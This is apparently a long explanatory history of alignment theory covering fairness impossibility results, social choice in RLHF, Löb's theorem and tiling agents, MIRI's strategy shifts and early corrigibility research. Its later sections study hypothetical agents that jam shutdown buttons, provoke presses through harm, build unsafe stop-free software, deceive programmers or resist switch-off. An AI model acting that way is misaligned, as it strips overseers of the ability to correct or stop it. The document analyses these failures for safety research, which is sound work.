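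Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used four quantities. The base rate *p* is the share of a group who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, and counting people in each category gives

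FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

A score can have a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people and still have different FPRs if the base rates differ. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people reoffend and the score correctly flags 400 of them. A PPV of 0.8 means it flags 500 people in total, including 100 of the 500 who do not reoffend, for an FPR of 0.20. In the second group the base rate is 0.2. The score correctly flags 160 of the 200 reoffenders and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800 people, for an FPR of 0.05. If both groups instead had an FPR of 0.10 and an FNR of 0.2, 89 percent of flagged people in the first group would reoffend, but only 67 percent in the second.

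In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that express probabilities. Calibration requires that, in each group, 70 percent of the people who score 0.7 reoffend, and so on for every other score. Balance requires that reoffenders have the same average score *y* in both groups, and that non-reoffenders have the same average score *x*. Calibration implies that a group's average score equals its base rate *p*, the share of its members who reoffend, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, which rearranges to (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*(1 − *y*). Two groups with different base rates can satisfy this with the same *x* and *y* only if *x* is 0 and *y* is 1, which means perfect prediction.

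*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) summarized the problem as "You can't have it all". Some researchers settled for approximate fairness. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), for instance, treats the criteria as matters of degree and trades one against another. This approach works well if the base rates are close. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.45, the example above gives false positive rates of 0.20 and 0.16, a gap that many people might tolerate. The approach helps much less with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2. Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved that nearly meeting all their conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

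Others argued that some of the criteria are not requirements of fairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues this about equal false positive rates. One reason to doubt that fairness requires equal rates is that the rates depend on how risk is spread within a group. If a court detains everyone whose risk exceeds 50 percent, a group with many members at 60 percent will have more false positives than one whose members are nearly all at 5 or 95 percent, even though the court treats people with the same risk alike. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) takes unfairness to mean wrongful discrimination, and concludes that poor calibration is unfair in some uses and not in others. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), calibration suits a doctor reading a clinical score, while equal false positive rates suit detention decisions, where a false positive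 is a person held who would not have offended. That seems right about the harm of a false positive, but equalising the rates usually means detaining people in one group at a lower level of risk than in the other.

A third response was to reform the decision. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), Ben Green objected that the theorems take the populations and the stakes as given. A government can try to reduce the inequalities that make base rates differ, or it can change what follows from a high score. The identity still holds, but a false positive does far less harm if a high score brings an offer of help instead of detention.

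The theorems ended the search for a score that meets every fairness criterion when base rates differ, and they shifted much of the work to choosing among criteria. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) concludes that people can't avoid this choice by satisfying every criterion, so they have to compare the criteria for each application.

### First uses in alignment

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, mentioned Arrow's theorem mainly to set it aside. He thought it required that different people's preferences can't be compared and that people have no incentive to lie, and that these constraints might not bind an AI system. Sen had already made the point about comparing preferences. The constraint about lying comes from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, since Arrow's theorem has no such condition.

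Eckersley relied instead on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Philosophers have found sets of attractive principles that together rank possible worlds in a circle, so no objective function can respect them all. Eckersley proposed making the objective uncertain. Suppose the principles require A to be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. An AI system could give probability one third to each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, which are the rankings of the three voters in Condorcet's cycle. Each requirement then fails with probability one third. Eckersley proved that no other choice of probabilities can improve on this, because in a circle of *n* requirements at least one must fail with probability 1/*n* or more. He concluded that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not maximise an objective that ranks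 every outcome with certainty. He also conjectured that uncertain agents would be less inclined to disempower others.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applied Arrow's theorem and a paradox Sen published in 1970 to RLHF. In Sen's example, a prude would most like nobody to read a scandalous novel, but would rather read it himself than let a second man read it. The second man would most like the prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides only about his own reading, the second man reads the novel and the prude does not, yet both would prefer the prude to be the reader. Respecting private choices can therefore conflict with respecting a unanimous preference.

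Mishra concluded that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible", and advised developers to publish their voting rules and build models for specific groups of users. The advice may be sensible, but the argument for it is weak. Mishra's list of Arrow's conditions omits the requirement that a voting rule handle every combination of rankings, which is the condition Black's solution drops. His example of Sen's paradox, about three descriptions of a political party, contains no contradiction, because one of the descriptions satisfies both annotators' rights and every unanimous preference.

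### Human feedback as a Borda count

Asking which voting rule RLHF already follows proved more fruitful. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that when developers pool comparisons from many annotators, the reward model ranks outputs by Borda count.

Reward models usually follow the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that an annotator prefers output *a* to output *b* is 1/(1 + e^(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))), where *r* is the reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that these models rank outputs by Borda count, assuming that data are plentiful and that each output's reward can be set independently of the rest. Training adjusts the rewards until each output's predicted average win rate against the others matches the rate in the data. Because a higher reward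 always means a higher predicted win rate, the rewards put the outputs in order of their actual average win rates, which is the same as their order by Borda count.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the consequences with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. If each person compares every pair of colours, red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so RLHF favours red, although a majority likes blue best. Without green, blue would beat red by three to two. The order of red and blue therefore depends on a third option, which violates Arrow's independence condition. In a language model, an answer's reward can similarly depend on which other answers the developers sampled, including near-copies of it. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers that closely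 resemble many others.

In a higher-stakes example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college-admissions chatbot learns from its users, most of them well off, whether to mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. If mentioning it gives 10 points of benefit to the 20 percent who need it and annoys everyone else by 1 point, the average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but four comparisons in five go against mentioning it. They prove that, in general, no deterministic method can recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Sen's way out therefore needs information that ordinary preference data do not contain. Because the rule is a Borda count, annotators may also gain by misreporting their preferences.

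Their partial remedy is to learn a range of possible scores for each output, so that disagreement shows up as a wide range. They tested it on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25 percent of the time. A model that judged answers by the low end of their range did so 13 percent of the time, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only slightly lower, at 66 percent compared with 68.

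### New axioms and new rules

In December 2023 a workshop in Berkeley brought voting theorists and alignment researchers together. In a position paper that followed, Conitzer and colleagues recommended using voting theory to help decide who should give feedback, what form it should take, and how to combine it. They presented Arrow's theorem as an introduction to the many available voting rules rather than as a reason to give up.

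A real reward model cannot give each output its own independent reward, because it has to score outputs that were not in its training data. Ge, Halpern and colleagues therefore studied rewards that are weighted sums of an output's features in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). They proved that a wide class of training methods, including the standard one, can then violate unanimity, meaning that the model may score answer A below answer B even when everyone prefers A. Every standard voting rule satisfies unanimity, so this result is worse than Arrow's theorem would suggest.

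*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows how this can happen even with one annotator. Suppose the annotator values an answer at half its first feature plus all of its second. Answer *a* has features (1, 0), *b* has (0, 0) and *c* has (−0.01, 0.01), so their values are 0.5, 0 and 0.005, and the annotator slightly prefers *c* to *b*. Suppose also that the squares of the model's two weights must sum to 1. Separating *a* from the other two reduces the training loss far more than ordering *b* and *c* correctly, so training puts nearly all the weight on the first feature. Answer *c* then scores about −0.01 and falls below *b*. Disagreements among several annotators can limit the weights in much the same way, without any explicit constraint.

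Ge and colleagues responded by designing a rule that respects unanimity and reproduces the majority's ranking whenever that ranking is consistent and the model can express it. Their rule replaces the usual training method. Hollender and Kraiczy wanted to keep that method and first tried more flexible reward models, but they proved that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of any fixed width of two or more. They then turned to the data and showed that, under some further assumptions, standard training of a linear model respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly and the compared answers are always equally far apart. Real datasets are far from meeting these conditions, but the result gives developers something to aim for. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead calculates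 the smallest correction to individual answers' scores that would satisfy the axioms.

*Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) adapted Arrow's theorem to AI training, where developers see only a sample of people answering a sample of questions. If every question is yes or no, following the majority in a large enough sample comes close to the best result for the whole population. With three or more possible answers, a version of Arrow's theorem applies, but only if the combinations of answers the model can give allow a certain kind of cycle. The theorem can therefore be avoided by restricting the model's answers, rather than voters' preferences as Black had done.

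Several newer methods use randomness to choose an answer. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to produce a maximal lottery over answers. Researchers judge such methods by their distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average welfare to the average welfare the method delivers. Let β measure how reliably annotators choose the answer they value more. Halpern and colleagues report that for large β, the distortion is at least about β for standard RLHF and about β/2 for Nash learning. They also report that no method can do better than Nash learning when each person provides only one comparison.

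That limit applies when everyone receives the same lottery. Unlike an election, a chatbot can give different people different results. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use this to extend the guarantee to many overlapping groups at once. The upper bound on each group's distortion approaches (β/2)(e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1), which is about 1.3 when β is 2 and 2.1 when β is 4. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) instead proposes showing each user *k* answers to choose from, which can guarantee a win rate of *k*/(*k* + 1) against any rival's single answer, or three quarters with three answers.

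Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) returned to dishonest voting in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They assumed that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features. Under this assumption, two kinds of rule reward honesty. One follows the preferences of a randomly chosen person, and the other holds a separate vote on each choice the AI will face, so that nobody gains by exaggerating. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to the first because it uses chance, or to the second because it restricts the preferences people can have. Both take reported preferences as given and leave out the difficult step of estimating them from noisy comparisons.

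### Whether Arrow's theorem discouraged the work

Conitzer and colleagues write that Arrow's theorem "stimulated a huge literature" in voting theory, most of it about what happens when one of his conditions is weakened.

The influence of Arrow's theorem on alignment is harder to establish. Ge and colleagues noticed a sudden increase in papers on voting and RLHF in early 2024, more than seventy years after Arrow's proof and soon after chatbots trained on human feedback had become popular. The popularity of chatbots explains the timing much better than the theorem does. The Borda result did not depend on Arrow's theorem either. The main thing the new work took from Arrow was his method of writing down the conditions a rule should meet and finding out which of them can hold together.

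There is some evidence that Arrow's theorem has discouraged researchers from aggregating preferences. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, cites it as a reason to stop training models on averaged preferences. But Gârbacea concedes that the theorem's formal conditions do not transfer directly to RLHF, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise calls such results "suggestive but not directly dispositive". Most of Gârbacea's case rests on evidence that people and cultures want different things from a chatbot, which would support personalisation even without the theorem. Gârbacea also wants every personalised model to obey the same safety limits, but people disagree about those too, so somebody would still have to combine their views.

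Commercial practice seems largely unaffected. In June 2026 Halpern and colleagues still described the standard method as compressing everyone's preferences into a single reward. They add that many developers replace annotators' split judgements with the majority's choice before training.

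## Löb's theorem and machines that trust their successors, 2013 to 2024

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, affected alignment research more directly than Arrow's theorem did. MIRI's researchers encountered it around 2012, while trying to describe mathematically an AI system that designs a more capable successor and has good reason to trust it.

### Why one machine might need to trust another

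Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explained why this mattered to MIRI in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Instead of building a superintelligent system directly, people may build a less capable one that improves itself or writes its own replacement. The outcome would then depend on how well the first system reasoned about the second. Engineers already use formal logic to check software that must be extremely reliable, such as an autopilot, and a careful AI might do something similar before rewriting itself.

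Soares and Fallenstein thought that current methods could verify that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement. An AI general running a whole war would be much harder to verify, because it would think of strategies that nobody had listed in advance. Any system that builds a successor smarter than itself has the same difficulty. It can't work out beforehand what the successor will do in every situation, because then the successor would not be smarter. It has to reason in general terms, from the rules the successor follows to the safety of whatever the successor chooses. MIRI called this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is to predict minds better than one's own.

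Soares and Fallenstein did not expect practical AI systems to reason purely in formal logic. They compared their work to Claude Shannon's 1950 account of ideal chess, in which a player searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can do that, but programmers who have the idea of a tree can understand what a practical chess program is approximating.

### The obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studied agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the design repeats like a tile. In a simple version, agent A takes an action only if it has a proof, in a formal theory T such as Peano arithmetic, that the action is safe. Its proposed successor, B, finds proofs faster but follows the same rule with the same T.

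A cannot use the easy argument for building B, which is that B will act only on a proof in T that its action is safe, and whatever T proves is true, so whatever B does will be safe. A must carry out this argument inside T, and T cannot prove that whatever it proves is true.

Löb's theorem makes the difficulty precise: if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P", and add the assumption that P is false to get a larger theory T*. Then T* proves that T does not prove P. T* also proves that if T does not prove P, adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction, so T* proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, T* is inconsistent, which can happen only if T proves P.

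Now let P be "draining the reactor's coolant is safe". To approve B in general, A must prove, for every action B might take, that if T proves the action safe then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about draining the coolant only if T also proves that draining it is safe. The same holds for every other action, so if A could prove its general claim about B, T would prove every possible action safe, and a proof of safety in T would be no evidence that an action is safe. A can still approve B where it has checked B's particular action for itself, but then A has done the reasoning it would have left to B.

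A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a less technical guide to the paper, suggested that A only needs to establish that B will never act without a proof in T, and will never build anything that acts without one. A can establish this from B's design, and can conclude that a proof will exist for each of B's actions, but A still cannot infer from the existence of a proof that the action is safe.

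Another idea is for each agent to trust only theories weaker than its own. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₃ can approve a successor that reasons in T₂, because T₃ includes the assumption that whatever T₂ proves is true. That successor can approve one in T₁, which can approve one in T₀, where the chain stops. Starting at T₁₀₀ allows a hundred generations of successors. The levels can continue through infinite ordinals like those in Gentzen's consistency proof, but the chain still ends, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite. Each successor would also reason in a weaker logic than the machine that built it, despite being more capable.

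### Partial solutions

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff showed that technical devices can avoid the obstacle, though they thought this only partly resolved the underlying puzzle. One such device, Benja Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, gives every generation the same theory, which includes a symbol κ for some unspecified whole number. The theory replaces the principle "whatever this theory proves is true" with a slightly weaker one: if κ is above zero and the theory proves a statement about κ, the statement holds for κ − 1.

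Suppose agent A is considering building a successor, B, and each may act only if it proves that its action leads to no disaster for κ steps. When B acts, it will have a proof that the next κ steps are free of disaster, but A can conclude only that the next κ − 1 steps are. Building B takes one step, so if A also shows that this step is harmless, it has shown that κ steps in all are free of disaster, as its rule requires. A can therefore approve B, B can approve its own successor in the same way, and no generation loses logical strength.

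The principle is also true for every value of κ. It holds trivially when κ is zero. If the theory is true when κ is 7, then everything it proves about κ holds for 7, which is all the principle requires when κ is 8. The same reasoning extends from 8 to 9, and so on.

This works for goals such as avoiding disaster, which an agent can meet for any given number of steps. It fails for goals such as eventually pressing a button, because nobody can prove that the press will come within κ steps when κ might be zero. Full trust is also dangerous for such goals, a problem Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. If every generation can rely on the next to press the button, each may leave it to the next, and none ever presses it.

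Löb's theorem prevents A from trusting B, but it can also help two programs cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Soares and Fallenstein describe work by Mihály Bárász and colleagues on players that are programs able to read each other's code. Suppose each program cooperates if it can prove in T that the other will, and otherwise betrays. A proof in T that both cooperate would make both cooperate, and T can prove this from their code. So T proves "if T proves P, then P", where P is the statement "both cooperate". By Löb's theorem, T then proves P, and both programs cooperate.

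### From proof to probability

Practical agents are rarely certain of anything, so the obstacle might be peculiar to formal proof. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, *Understanding Trust*, 2025). An agent that gives "if T proves P, then P" a probability of 0.99 has not proved it, so Löb's theorem does not apply. But Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves, and Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of the same difficulties carried over into early probabilistic logics.

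In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász described a logic that can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, provided it never specifies those probabilities exactly. If the probability of a statement lies strictly between two bounds, the logic assigns probability 1 to that fact, but it may not determine the precise figure. For example, the sentence "this sentence has a probability below one half" must have a probability of exactly one half. If the probability were lower, the logic would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to the sentence. If it were higher, the logic would assign probability 1 to the sentence being false. At exactly one half, the logic can leave open which side of one half the probability falls on. They proved that a consistent assignment of probabilities with this property exists, but they did not find a way to compute one.

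*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave an algorithm for the wider problem of being uncertain about mathematics. Standard probability theory does not allow such uncertainty, because it requires anyone who is sure that 1 + 1 = 2 to be equally sure of everything that follows logically, including the 87,653rd digit of π. A logical inductor instead treats its probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true, and the price changes as the inductor computes for longer. Roughly, the prices must not allow any trader using a reasonably fast strategy to make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum.

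Suppose the market keeps pricing "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents. A trader who sells one share for each new digit gains 50 cents about nine times in ten and loses 50 cents otherwise. The average gain is 40 cents a share, or about $400 after a thousand digits, and the total grows without limit. The price for late digits must therefore settle near 10 cents, unless some fast method can predict them.

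The same requirement implies that the inductor learns what its own beliefs are and trusts its future beliefs more than its present ones. Roughly, conditional on later giving a statement a probability above 0.9, it now gives the statement a probability of at least about 0.9. This is a probabilistic version of "whatever I prove is true" that avoids the paradoxes of self-reference.

An agent deciding whether to build a successor would need much more. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently, does not make decisions, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. Such guarantees offer little assurance to an agent that must choose a successor soon. A successor also has goals and takes actions, and an agent may trust its own later beliefs without knowing whether another machine will act well on them.

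Löb's theorem led researchers to stop seeking an agent that proves its own theory trustworthy and to look for weaker kinds of trust that would still let it approve a successor. The theorem clearly influenced parametric polymorphism, which changes exactly the assumption that causes the problem, but its influence on MIRI's later changes of strategy is much harder to see.

### Why MIRI changed direction

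Nate Soares's *2018 Update* (2018) explained the engineering-heavy research that MIRI had begun the year before. Staff were writing software to test ideas for an alternative to gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which developers train neural networks. Agent Foundations also remained a major focus. Soares wrote that MIRI could now make progress with good engineers, whereas previously it had only known how to use an unusual kind of mathematician. It also had more money, and many of its staff were alarmed by how quickly machine learning was advancing.

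Soares counted early statements of the Löbian obstacle among MIRI's achievements. He also wrote that he had stumbled on a solution to the original tiling problem and would publish it "soon. Or, at least, eventually". A MIRI fundraising post at the time described several other recent results as small by comparison. Soares does not seem to have published the paper, so outsiders cannot judge the solution. Even if it was wrong, his belief that he had solved the problem is good evidence that he did not abandon it as hopeless.

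In *Embedded Agency*, two other MIRI researchers, Demski and Garrabrant (2019), placed the problem of trusting a successor within a broader one. They observed that traditional theories treat an agent as if it stood outside its environment. A real agent is part of the world and smaller than it, and has to reason about itself as one more physical object.

When MIRI gave up on the engineering-heavy directions in 2020, Soares was unsure whether they had failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the underlying theory. The last possibility comes closest to blaming a formal result, but it concerned the theory behind the newer work. He was more certain that progress was too slow, given how soon he thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, might arrive. More abstract research continued, including Garrabrant's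 attempt to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and the world.

In January 2024 MIRI published a strategy that put policy and communications ahead of research. Its staff had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected, and in a fall 2023 poll MIRI researchers' median forecast was nine years until AGI. MIRI also conceded that the field, including MIRI itself, had made little progress relative to what the problem required.

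Meanwhile, MIRI's staff had become more hopeful about an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development, since the public and politicians had responded to their warnings better than they had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for a worldwide moratorium was the magazine's most visited page for a week. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives the same two reasons for the change, less hope for a technical solution and somewhat more hope for government action. One contributor to the strategy post dissented, arguing that MIRI was still best at research and that its Agent Foundations experience could support work on safety standards.

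MIRI (2024) announced in June that it was parting with the Agent Foundations team. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, doubted that it could produce significant results in time, given how fast AI was advancing. MIRI had considered keeping the team as a separately funded group under its legal umbrella. Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.

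MIRI cited the pace of AI at each change of direction, and slow research progress in both 2020 and 2024. The two reasons form one judgement, because progress is too slow only relative to a deadline. MIRI did not blame Löb's theorem in any of these statements. By 2024 it was campaigning to stop frontier AI development and had an interest in stressing how fast AI was advancing, but Soares had already given that reason in 2018, in a post meant partly to recruit engineers. The moves also fit this explanation, since MIRI's leaders turned to policy rather than to mathematics outside the theorem's scope, and the theorists who left intended to continue as independent researchers. The theorem may still have contributed by slowing work on an already difficult subject.

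### Agent foundations after MIRI

Demski and colleagues returned to tiling in 2025 and sketched conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties over time. Armstrong's remark had lacked a positive result of this kind. They studied several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making any observations. An agent that decides afresh after each observation may want to bind its later self to an earlier plan, but an updateless agent already follows that plan.

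Some of the former MIRI team have since regrouped at Resolution, a nonprofit originally called Sequent. Clark (2026) reported on it under that name in *Import AI 461* in June 2026. Its founders came from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, an alignment theory startup. Resolution is pursuing a mix of theory, experiments and automated research, and argues that theory helps researchers choose which automated work to pursue. Its *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a team that is growing rapidly and hiring theorists and engineers. Coefficient Giving was formerly called Open Philanthropy.

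In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists Demski and Garrabrant among the team's five initial members, and tiling agents among the earlier work they want to build on. One of their first projects concerns trust and legitimacy. Gillen largely shares the view of how much time is left that led MIRI to let the team go. Gillen expects the research to be of little use if superintelligence comes soon, and ranks efforts to delay superintelligence above most technical work. The team hopes to use AI to speed up its research, though Gillen does not know how much that will help.

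## The first attempts at an agent that accepts shutdown, 2014 to 2021

While MIRI's researchers studied how a machine could trust its successor, some of them also asked how people could keep the ability to correct either machine. An AI system with the wrong goal usually has a reason to resist correction, because it will achieve less of that goal if people switch it off or change the goal. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues called a system corrigible if it cooperates with correction despite that reason. They studied an agent with a shutdown button as a simple model of the general problem, and did not expect anyone to fit such buttons to real machines.

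### Five requirements for a button

Their model has three steps. The agent acts, people press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The designers have written two utility functions. The normal one describes the agent's ordinary work and may contain mistakes, while the shutdown one rewards stopping safely. The task is to combine them into a single utility function that meets five requirements:

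- The agent has reason to shut down if people press the button.
- It has no reason to prevent them from pressing it.
- It has no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to.
- It has reason to build other agents, including its own successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, it pursues the normal utility function.

The obvious way to combine the two functions is to use the normal function if nobody presses the button and the shutdown function if somebody does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, shutting down is worth 0, and the chance of a press is one half. The agent's expected value is 5. If it can jam the button at a loss of 1, it gets 9 for certain, so it jams the button. Making shutdown worth 20 creates the opposite problem, because the agent now gains by causing a press. An agent that cannot reach the button might do something harmful to make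 people press it.

Soares and colleagues doubted that penalising an agent for deceiving its programmers would help. An agent that still gains from deception will look for a kind that the penalty's definition misses. They compared adding the penalty to repairing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element, and thought it unwise to build a machine that searches for such deceptions at all.

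### Utility indifference

Armstrong proposed compensating the agent for shutting down. In the example, the agent receives a correction of 10 after the button is pressed. Shutting down is then worth 0 + 10 = 10, the same as normal operation, so the agent is indifferent to whether the button is pressed. Jamming the button would leave it with only 9. The agent still obeys after a press because it receives the correction whatever it does next. If continuing to work scores −5 on the shutdown function, disobeying brings a total of 5, while shutting down brings 10.

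A fixed correction of 10 soon goes wrong. If the agent's prospects improve to 15, it again has reason to keep people from the button, and if they fall to 4, it has reason to seek a press. Soares and colleagues therefore set the correction separately for each first action the agent might take:

correction = (expected normal utility if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown utility if somebody presses).

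The first term makes up for the work the agent loses. The second removes any advantage shutdown has of its own, so if shutting down were worth 3, the correction would be 7. This agent provably shuts down after the button is pressed. Before that, it chooses exactly as if it had the normal utility function and were sure that nobody would press the button.

### How the construction fails

An agent that is sure nobody will press the button has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery. Safe software, which halts the machinery on command, takes more effort to write, so normal operation is worth 9 with safe software and 10 with unsafe software. If people press the button, the shutdown function gives 0 if the machinery halts and −1,000 if it does not. With the safe software, the correction is 9 − 0 = 9, so the agent gets 9 whether or not anyone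 presses the button. With the unsafe software, the correction is 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so the agent gets 10 either way. It therefore writes the unsafe software. Soares and colleagues proved that it would do so however little effort this saved and however bad the resulting disaster, so the construction fails the fourth requirement entirely.

They traced this failure to a tension between the fourth and fifth requirements. An agent that pursues only the normal function would not spend resources on a stop mechanism, and the fifth requirement seems to require such an agent. Telling the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what resources that took would not solve the problem either, because it might then spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

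The construction also gives the agent a reason to have its button pressed after bad luck. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected normal utility without a press is 10, and the correction raises the value of a press to 10 as well. The agent now expects 10 instead of 5, so it builds the arm, even though the arm can't change how the coin lands. An agent that can't reach its own button might commit to doing damage whenever its work goes badly, so that people will press the button for it.

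These proofs rule out one way of combining two utility functions. Soares and colleagues thought it "possible that no simple combination" of that form would work, but they did not prove it, and they called the problem wide open. They suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix the failure with the coin, but expected that giving the agent an incentive to maintain the button would be harder. They also raised the possibility of giving up utility maximisation, and Elliott Thornley later proved theorems in that direction.

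### Learners that ignore interruptions

In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Armstrong set aside the requirement that an agent preserve its button and asked only whether common learning algorithms would learn to avoid interruptions. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, summarises their results. Suppose a robot earns 10 for loading boxes at a dock, where people halt it half the time, and 8 for stacking them in a storeroom, where nobody halts it. A robot using the Sarsa algorithm values each place by what happened there, so it learns that the dock is worth 5 and moves to the storeroom. A robot using Q-learning values each place by the best action available there. Halting it does not change what loading is worth, so it stays at the dock. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a simple change makes Sarsa disregard interruptions too.

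This was not a general solution to building off switches, although news reports treated it as one. As Arbital explains, Q-learning ignores interruptions because it cannot represent them, and an AI system that understood its own situation would probably not have this limitation. The results also assume that the agent cannot modify itself. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) classed approaches of this kind as "ignorance" and listed them alongside indifference and a rival approach based on uncertainty.

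### The off-switch game

An agent can have a positive reason to leave its off switch alone if it is uncertain about what a person values. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which lets the person switch it off.

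Suppose the robot assigns a 60 percent probability to the action being worth 10 to the person and a 40 percent probability to it being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the person chooses correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational person, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

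Waiting helps the robot because the person's decision carries information. If people pressed the switch at random, waiting could never beat the better of the other two options. Waiting also helps only if the person is competent. In the example, the robot does better to act at once if the person chooses wrongly more than 40 percent of the time. A robot that is certain the action is worth 10 will bypass the switch if there is any chance that the person will make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this was sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a very uncertain robot defers readily but is too inefficient to be useful.

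Soares and colleagues had already considered uncertainty as a solution and found it inadequate. They imagined programmers who tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to learn what satisfies them. The machine would be unsure what satisfies people but certain that satisfaction is the goal. It might therefore investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop the drugging.

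With support from MIRI, Carey (2017) expressed this worry as a game with numerical payoffs in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's version, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. A safe action is worth 1. One time in ten, a programming error reverses a sign, and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 or 54. Both exceed 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders. The person therefore loses 50 in 5 percent of games, or 2.5 per game on average, and the other games can't make up for this because the person never gains more than 2 in any of them.

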